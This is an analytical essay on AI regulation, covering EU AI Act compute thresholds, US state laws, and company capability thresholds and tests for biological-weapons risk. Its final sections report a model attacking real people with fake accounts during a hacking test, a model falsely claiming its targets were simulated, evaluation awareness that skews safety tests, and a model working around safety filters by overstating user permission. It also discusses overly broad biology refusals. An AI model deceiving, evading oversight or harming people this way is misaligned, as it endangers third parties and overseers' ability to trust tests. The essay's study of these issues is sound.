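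Most of GAMIN's social criteria were unlike compute. A mother's nationality does not cause a disability, although it may be associated with poverty or poor access to a doctor. Some of the medical criteria were closer to compute, since an illness during pregnancy can harm a child directly.

A compute threshold differs from Castel's risk factors in what happens when people try to avoid the rule. A mother cannot change her age or, usually, her nationality to avoid a visit, and if she could, her child would be no healthier. A developer can stay below 10^25 FLOP by training a smaller model or using less text. If it changes nothing else, its model will be less capable as a result, so the threshold will have reduced the capability it was meant to detect. But a developer that finds a more efficient training method can stay below the threshold without giving up any capability, which is one reason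 to doubt that the threshold will remain accurate.

The causal argument also goes only as far as capability. High capability may be necessary for some disasters, but whether a capable model contributes to one also depends on who can use it, what tools and permissions it has, and how well its safeguards work. The statement in Recital 111 that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" leaves out these other conditions.

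### No catastrophes to count

An actuarial rule needs a record of past outcomes. The designers of tools for predicting violence could follow patients and prisoners after release, France's family-benefits agency has results from random inspections, and even GAMIN's designers could have counted later disabilities. No such record exists for AI catastrophes.

SB 53 describes the outcome to be avoided fairly precisely. This is a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes, in certain ways such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. To calculate a risk from experience, a regulator would need to know how many models above and below the compute threshold had contributed to such incidents.

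A clean record would reveal very little. Suppose that 30 models have passed the threshold and none has contributed to a catastrophe. If each had the same probability p of doing so, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no catastrophe at all would be

(1 − p)^30

If each model independently carries the same risk of causing a disaster, the chance that 30 models all prove harmless stays above 5 per cent until that risk reaches about 9.5 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, 30 harmless models are therefore compatible with a risk of anything from zero to nearly one in ten per model. To rule out a risk of one in a thousand by the same standard, the regulator would need about 3,000 harmless models, and one in a thousand is still a high chance of a disaster on this scale.

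The evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests, because the models are neither alike nor independent. Developers copy one another's methods, so a weakness in one model may be present in many. New models are more capable than old ones, so the good record of the old ones may not apply to them. Safeguards may also have prevented harm. A regulator who sees a model cause no trouble cannot tell whether it was harmless or well guarded, much as a social worker could not tell whether a child had done well because of the help the family received.

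For the same reason, nobody can calculate what share of models above the threshold are false positives. Researchers have at least rough estimates of how common violence is and how well a flag predicts it, but they have neither for AI catastrophes.

This does not make the threshold arbitrary. Nuclear regulators could not wait for enough meltdowns to calculate a rate either, and they relied partly on analysing how a reactor might fail. The argument for regulating by compute similarly starts from what large models can do and how people might misuse them, rather than from a count of past disasters. Researchers can already check one of the recital's criteria, that the threshold predict capabilities, by measuring how closely compute tracks performance on capability tests. Whether the threshold predicts the associated systemic risk is largely a matter of judgement.

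The evidence for compute as a risk factor is almost the opposite of the evidence for the factors Castel had in mind. Tools for predicting violence are based on measured outcomes, but often nobody can explain why a factor is correlated with violence. There is a fairly good explanation of how compute produces capability, but no measured rate of the resulting harm.

### How a factor becomes a quality again

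Castel's planners broke the individual down into factors, whereas the EU Act starts with a factor and uses it to describe an individual model. The provider reports an amount of computing, the Act treats this as evidence of high-impact capabilities, and the model becomes "a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Like "dangerous patient", this phrase presents a possible future event as an existing property. The Commission must also publish a list of such models, subject to trade secrets. Even the usual description of the law omits the factor. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing, says that the Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", although compute usually triggers the duties.

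The resemblance to dangerousness is closest in how the Commission treats safeguards. A provider may show that its model is less capable than the law presumes, but according to the Commission's guidelines it cannot avoid classification by citing its safeguards. A model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. This is sensible because a company exempted for its safeguards would no longer be required by these duties to maintain them. But it is somewhat like the treatment of nineteenth-century asylum patients, whose good behaviour did not count against the label of dangerousness.

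The English presumption of 2003 likewise turned a factor, a previous conviction, into a finding about the person in court. The offender then faced indefinite imprisonment, whereas an AI provider faces tests, reports and security work, so the EU can tolerate many more mistaken presumptions.

The EU label also differs from dangerousness in a way that favours the Act. Only a violent act could prove that a patient had been dangerous, but a company can test a model's capabilities before anyone comes to harm and use poor results to contest the presumption. The EU standard is also relative, whereas psychiatrists did not judge a patient's dangerousness by comparison with newer patients. High-impact capabilities are those that match the most advanced models of the time, so a model that would have qualified one year may fall short a few years later only because others have overtaken it.

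In form, the EU threshold is a risk factor until notification. After that, it supports a claim about the particular model, and the provider can partly test and contest that claim. California's and New York's laws stay closer to a pure risk factor, because they impose duties above a compute threshold without presuming anything about the particular model.

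## Which models do compute thresholds catch and miss?

The duties begin before anyone has tested the model, so a compute threshold's usefulness depends on which models it selects. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk", but they think regulators have nothing better for deciding which models to look at first.

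### The case for a first filter

A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, so a regulator can require precautions during training, such as protecting a half-trained model from theft. A regulator that waited for test results would be too late to do this. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can also confirm roughly how much compute a developer has used without seeing the model's design or training data.

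Compute also indicates how much a developer can spend. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, not counting staff or experiments. Universities and small firms can rarely spend that much, so they mostly escape the duties. A 2025 article by the research institute Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter adds that compute is comparable across organisations. An operation counts the same at Meta as at Google, whereas two companies' capability tests may differ in difficulty and in how hard the testers tried.

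Heim and Koessler conclude from these features that the cruder a criterion is, the less burdensome and more easily reversed the duties attached to it should be. Compute can justify notifying the regulator, running a round of tests and taking some temporary precautions, but the model's long-term safeguards should depend on the test results. American environmental regulators already assess polluted sites this way. They first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and assess the site thoroughly only if it does.

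Examining every model would overwhelm the regulator. In July 2025, the European Commission decided that its rules for general-purpose models would start at about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had by then found at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be. A year later, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. That is too few to test several hundred models properly, and developers keep releasing new ones. Jeanneret defended selective screening of children for the same reason in 1974, when there were too few doctors to examine them all.

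### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI estimates that developers used at least 10^25 FLOP to train 33 publicly disclosed models, and it could not rule out 22 more. The newest models on its list date from about mid-2025, so the total must be higher by now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

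The list also shows how hard it is for the public to check compute. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models, because most developers don't publish the necessary details. For many of the others, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, which measure the capabilities that compute is supposed to predict. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 25 models with a numerical estimate are within that factor of the threshold. The Commission can demand the figure, but a journalist or a rival company often could not tell whether a developer had wrongly failed to notify the Commission.

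### Why the same compute buys more ability

The EU's figure dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to train models more efficiently. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued for three years, there would be 36 ÷ 8 = 4.5 halvings, and

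10^25 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP

would buy what 10^25 bought at the start. The estimate is uncertain. Halving times of five and fourteen months, the ends of the range they considered plausible, give savings of about 150-fold and sixfold. Even at the slow end, a developer could now stay well below the threshold with a model that would have been far above it in 2023.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler, which would make them 64 times bigger after three years. A fixed threshold therefore gets worse over time, because it catches more and more models that are far from the frontier and the models it misses become more capable every year.

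Reasoning training, a late stage in which the developer rewards a model for solving problems step by step, makes the problem worse. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard competition mathematics. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer, but the additional training probably used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's original training. A developer that had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model could add a tenth for reasoning training, and the total would be only 9.9 × 10^24.

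In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving all such later training out of the count, because it typically used about 1 per cent of the original compute and counting it again for every new version would be a burden. The EU counts it, which now looks like the better choice. According to Epoch AI, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months in 2025. That pace could not last long, since a stage that uses a tenth of the original compute would equal it after one more tenfold increase, but a stage that large belongs in the total. The total still treats all operations as equal, although an operation spent on reasoning training may add much more ability than one spent on ordinary text.

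Computation at the time of use does not count at all. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in one attempt out of five, and the user can run a test to recognise a correct answer. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

The user has raised the success rate from 20 to 89 per cent without any further training. Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model a much better programmer by giving it access to other software and to databases. A regulator that knows only the training compute cannot know how much computing power or which tools users will later give the model.

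### Borrowing ability from another model

A developer can also transfer ability between models through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute. Much of what the student can do comes from the teacher's training, which the EU's count leaves out. Artificial training text, which the EU does count, took about a quarter of the compute budget for the main training run of Microsoft's phi-4 model.

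According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a smaller or more efficient version of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did. But this classification determines only whether the Act's basic rules apply, and most of the safety duties apply to the higher, systemic-risk tier.

Companies often fine-tune models that another company built, which means training them further on a narrower set of data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model takes on the provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. For Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25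 FLOP. An earlier draft used that lower limit for all such models, and Pinsent Masons reported at the time that the AI Office knew of no existing modification large enough to reach it. Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run can improve a model by as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A company could therefore change a model's abilities considerably without coming near the limit. The original provider keeps its duties, but it may never learn what the other company did.

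*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, 2025) examines several of these techniques: fine-tuning, reusing one model to train another, expanding a small trained model into a larger one, and using unusually large amounts of computation when the model is run. Any of these could let a developer keep or increase a model's capabilities while reporting less training compute. Compute is hard to circumvent, as Heim and Koessler claim, only while methods stay the same. Developers change their methods constantly, usually to save money, and a model that falls below the threshold for that reason is no less capable than one whose developer was trying to avoid the law.

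### A capable model below the threshold

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provides a well-documented case. It reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then gave the model reasoning training, which by Epoch AI's estimate took about a fifth as much compute again. The score of this version, R1-Zero, on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent. The total was still only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The finished product, R1, came out in January 2025 and performed about as well on mathematics and programming tests as OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI thinks is probably above the threshold. The Act is meant to cover models that match the most advanced ones, and on these tests R1 did. By the law's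 own standard it looks like a false negative.

False positives are much harder to identify. Many of the models on Epoch AI's list are old and no longer impressive, but nobody has shown that any of them is harmless, and the absence of known harm so far proves little. Still, two of Meta's models show that the threshold misclassifies at least one model. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and took roughly 6 × 10^24, and said that it performed about as well. If models this capable need the additional duties, the threshold misses the smaller one; otherwise, it catches the larger one needlessly. The larger model may be better on obscure facts, but the sixfold difference in compute greatly exaggerates the difference between them.

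### Hooker's objection and Newsom's veto

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast. She concluded that the thresholds then in place were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

Heim and Koessler concede much of this. In their account, compute is correlated with a model's errors in predicting text, those errors with its capabilities, and its capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. If each had a strength of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be only 0.8^3 ≈ 0.51. But they reply that Hooker misjudged the purpose of thresholds. A threshold only needs to start an inquiry, and the correlation may justify testing a model even if it can't show that the model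 is dangerous.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since an unnecessary test wastes some money but does little other harm. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because a model below the threshold never reaches the second stage, however good the tests there are. France's data-protection authority made the same point about the children GAMIN did not select.

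The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but this is a partial remedy. The scientific panel that can alert it to such models was in place from 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. However, somebody has to notice the model first, and the Act doesn't require developers below the threshold to run the tests that would reveal the model's capabilities.

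Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, gave similar reasons for vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom wrote that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

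The argument that a threshold only needs to start an inquiry applies better to a duty to notify than to SB 1047. Under that bill, developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely before they could start training it, and would have had to take reasonable care that it did not cause catastrophic harm. By Heim and Koessler's own rule of proportion, duties that heavy need a better criterion than compute alone. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but relied mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, so he evidently found the threshold acceptable when it triggered lighter duties.

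### The EU threshold under review

The EU's threshold has been under political pressure since at least the summer of 2025. France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). This may have mattered to France because the French company Mistral has two models on Epoch AI's list, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law.

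The Commission listed the review among its priorities for 2026, but in April Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to an update. The July amendments to the Act, summarised in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed deadlines for many high-risk systems and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, but did not change the threshold. So when officials began enforcing the rules for systemic-risk models in August, they used a figure chosen for the technology of 2023. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed it.

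The Commission's hesitation is understandable, because the law does not specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to amend it. Better algorithms let developers build capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more efficient hardware makes compute cheaper, and raising the threshold may be reasonable when more and smaller companies cross it as a result.

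### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold would shorten the list but leave DeepSeek's R1 even further below it. If the EU adopted 10^26, the figure California and New York use, only two of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate would remain, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3. R1's compute is about a twenty-fifth of that figure. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch R1 would bring in many weaker models, and the evaluation unit would again have too many to examine.

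A regulator could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. If it covered every model with at least a tenth of the compute of Grok-3, the largest on Epoch AI's list at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, six of the 25 would qualify. The number would stay manageable as training runs grew. However, a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would qualify, because that might depend on a rival's secret project. A relative threshold would also end a developer's duties for a model once another was trained with much more compute. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better one appears, so ending those duties makes sense if the aim is to study the frontier, but not if it is to prevent such harm.

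Epoch AI gives another reason to doubt that a new number would be enough. Developers are changing the kinds of training they use as well as becoming more efficient at the original kind. Regulators could account for the efficiency gains by adjusting the threshold from time to time, but researchers know little about how much each kind of training adds to capability or how the kinds interact. Regulators could use "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better methods, so that the compute for a model trained five times as efficiently as a reference model would count five times as much. But someone would first have to measure that efficiency, and the result would be open to dispute in a way that a simple count of operations is not.

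### Using several criteria

Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users to catch the most widely used. A rule that covers models with either high compute or many users misses fewer dangerous models but catches more harmless ones, while a rule that requires both does the reverse. Neither user numbers nor test results are available before training begins, so rules that apply at that stage would still have to rely on compute. Developers may also find it easier to keep a model's score low on a particular test than to reduce compute without losing capability.

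The Commission already has a long list of additional criteria in Annex XIII. In October 2025 it published research reports that included proposals for identifying high-impact capabilities and for using a model's reach as a criterion (European Commission, 2025). Adding factors would probably make the selection more accurate, provided that someone checked them against later test results. It would also bring the rule closer to GAMIN, whose 170 factors doctors could not agree on. A provider can work out whether it has passed 10^25 FLOP, but it cannot easily predict how officials will weigh a model's autonomy against its number of users.

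### Regulating the developer

Others propose that lawmakers choose which companies to regulate, rather than which models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes this and suggests a company's annual spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Epoch AI also mentions regulating organisations, as a way to avoid arguments about which kinds of compute to count. Such a rule could cover a large developer's distilled models and those it uses only internally, however much compute each one took. It would also direct attention to matters that concern the company more than any one model, such as its security and whether its staff can report problems.

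California and New York have only partly adopted company-based rules, since their heaviest duties apply only to companies that exceed both a revenue threshold and a compute threshold. The laws therefore miss a rich developer whose best model falls just below the compute threshold, and they impose only lighter duties on a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold much. A rule based only on spending would avoid both problems, but it could still miss a company that built a highly capable model on a small budget, just as a compute threshold misses R1.

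A rule that selects companies also leaves open which of their models should be examined closely. A large developer may have dozens of models and versions at any time, and cannot test all of them equally thoroughly. The company would decide which ones to examine closely unless the law told it how to choose.

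## Do capability tests judge a category or a particular system?

Large AI developers decide which models need special care by describing dangerous abilities in advance and testing important new models for them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such plans in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The plans were voluntary at first, but legislators have since built on them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies meet the Act's duties, asks its signatories to define levels of risk and say what they will do at each.

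### Thresholds in the company frameworks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on how the company tested its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, defines two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

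OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have similar thresholds. The table compares Anthropic's wording with their 2025 versions.

| | Anthropic (2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | CB-1 and CB-2 | High and Critical | Critical capability level |
| Lower level for biology | Significant help to people with a basic technical background | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Help to people with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
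| Higher level for biology | The model can replace scarce world-leading specialists | An expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could do the engineering without human help | None |

The companies use different standards to judge how much help a model gives. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so it counts help that people could now get from a rival's chatbot. Google DeepMind refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people would try to make a weapon as well as on what the model can do. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

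In OpenAI's 2025 version, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them even during development. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1*, reported in September that OpenAI said its Astra model had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

None of these descriptions refers to an actual model, and in this respect the companies resemble Castel's planners. But a large training run does not by itself put a model in the category, because someone has to examine the model first. The closest French parallel is therefore the disability law of 1975 rather than GAMIN, since under that law a commission assessed each person.

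### How Anthropic examined three models

Anthropic applied its biology thresholds to three new models in autumn 2026: Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Each time it decided that the model did not reach CB-2.

The testers mostly used an early version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. On two long virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. It did badly on a test of designing DNA that would get past suppliers' safety screening, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because a design that passes might not work in reality.

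Small changes to a test can reorder the models. On the older version of the virology test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, but on the updated version Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it treats all its recent top models as CB-1 without claiming to be certain that they qualify.

Deciding on CB-2 took more human judgement. Experts worked with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

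In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a crop's defence against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the teams included experts in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. The model seems to have made up for most of the missing expertise, which looks like evidence for CB-2. But other testers found that the model produced few new ideas, presented guesses as facts, and made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Anthropic gave these weaknesses more weight than the results of the exercise.

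Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. Several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 had not improved, so Anthropic made the same decision.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for the next model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams had done with it in a 16-hour exercise, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2 but wanted to know what result would have put it above. He also doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

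Several of the CB-1 tests have a published pass mark, but for CB-2 Anthropic decides by weighing ratings, scores and impressions, much as an assessor does in structured professional judgement. Unlike violence researchers, Anthropic has no record of outcomes to check its decisions against. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model was probably below CB-2 but criticises Anthropic for relying on a few experts without a third-party check.

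### Safeguards below the threshold

Anthropic restricted the use of Mythos 5 without waiting for it to reach CB-2. When it released the model earlier in 2026, it called its decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It therefore blocked a wider range of biology requests and kept the wider restrictions for Mythos 5.1's public version and for Opus 5.5.

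The company had acted under uncertainty before, when it described its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as "a precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that because companies already make many decisions under this kind of uncertainty, they should define warning levels for it, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model removes.

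The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's policy used to refer to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but version 3.3 refers instead to substituting for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new threshold is more precise but seems harder to meet, since a model might help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best member. A company that writes its own category can revise it as its models get close to meeting it.

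Acting on doubt restricts some people needlessly, as it did in the asylum, but here some of the mistakes come to light. Biologists complain when a model refuses an innocent question, and the company can review what its filters blocked. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives. Anthropic still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* concedes that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Needless refusals are harder to count among these requests, because the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon and the company often cannot tell which the user intends.

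### From a test score to added danger

Both thresholds concern what people could do with a model, but most automated tests measure what the model can do by itself. In simplified form, the danger that a model adds is

added expected harm = number of attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

A virology score measures none of these quantities directly. A high score may be evidence that the model raises an attacker's chance of success, but the attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and could have found some of the same information elsewhere.

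Anthropic has therefore run trials with people. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. In 2025 the company reported that plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those written with only the internet. This comparison measures Claude's help more directly, but turning a good plan into a successful experiment takes much more work.

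For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into two groups in the summer of 2025 and gave them practical laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading language models of the time. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them.

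Models of that generation had already done very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, twice the experts' average. A regulator who judged danger by that score would have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

But the trial does not rule out that the models helped. With so few successes, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with the models to six points better, which would almost double the control group's success rate. The people with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

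The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the result may no longer hold even for novices. It also has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams. The evidence about skilled users comes mainly from exercises like the one for Mythos 5.2, where 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in time without the model. Those are the participants' opinions, whereas Hong and colleagues had a control group.

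### One model, several systems

A CB-2 test examines a particular model, but not necessarily the system that customers use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strict biology and cybersecurity filters and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser filters and approved organisations can apply for it. A capability threshold puts both in the same category. To judge how likely either is to cause harm, an official would also have to look at the filters and the users.

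*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its filters blocked some questions and sent others to the weaker Opus 4.8. Even professional testers could not easily tell which model had answered.

A system can also change after release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly asks models from ten developers 542 biology questions, some harmless and some hazardous. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most results were steady through October, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions jumped from about 37 to 57 per cent in early November. A test at launch would have poorly predicted how that system behaved a few weeks later.

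Sometimes the danger depends mainly on who is using the model. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. No test of the model alone could have identified these scientists, so the company had to judge particular people by what they were doing.

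### The Code's sources of risk

The EU's Code of Practice covers more risks than the biology thresholds do. Under the Code, providers of systemic-risk models should consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they should look for three kinds of risk source.

Capabilities include planning over long periods, evading human oversight and automating AI research. Propensities include ignoring what users intended, breaking the law and resisting attempts to change the model's goals. The remaining sources are mostly circumstances of use, including the tools a model can access, how closely people supervise it, how many people use it and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

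The list corrects the Act's Recital 111, which attributes systemic risks to high capabilities alone. A provider that follows the Code must examine something close to a particular system. But the Code still gives priority to capabilities, because providers must define their risk levels in terms of capabilities and may add propensities.

Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind addresses the danger that a model might undermine human control by asking whether the model can work out its situation and get around basic oversight. If it can, the company no longer relies on the model's good intentions. Anthropic asks whether people depend heavily on a model, whether it has wide access to sensitive assets, and whether it could pursue a goal and hide what it was doing. Neither company has to show that a model is inclined to do harm before taking precautions, which is sensible, because inclination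 is much harder to test.

### Can tests reveal what a model tends to do?

A model that solves a difficult problem in a test has shown that it can solve such problems. Propensity is harder to test, because a model may be able to behave badly but not do so during the test.

An accident in July 2026 produced unusually direct evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills when the model tried to attack real people outside the test. It used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

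AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often wrote in its reasoning that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model has written that nothing is real.

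Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in these tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the tests. Either would produce the same good results, so the results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

This recognition, called evaluation awareness, has become common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests AISI ran on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This does not show that the model was sure, or that it behaved any better as a result.

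A calculation shows how much could depend on that. Imagine a model that would misbehave in one in ten real situations, and give it 100 independent tests. If it behaves in tests as it does in real life, the chance that it passes them all is

0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003

so a perfect record would be strong evidence against such a tendency. Now let it behave perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and let it suspect one in 96 cases out of 100. Only four tests still measure its ordinary conduct, and the chance of a perfect record is

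0.9^4 ≈ 0.66.

Under the second assumption, 100 clean results provide very little information. Nobody knows whether Mythos 5.2 fits that assumption. If a model suspected it was being tested just as often in ordinary work as in tests, and behaved well in both for that reason, it would be safe enough in practice while the suspicion lasted.

Evaluation awareness could put examiners in the position of the 1874 asylum doctors, for whom a patient's good behaviour proved nothing. They can avoid this by looking for evidence outside the tests. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. At that rate, ten million outputs could still include up to a thousand such cases. The company also raised its estimate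 of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

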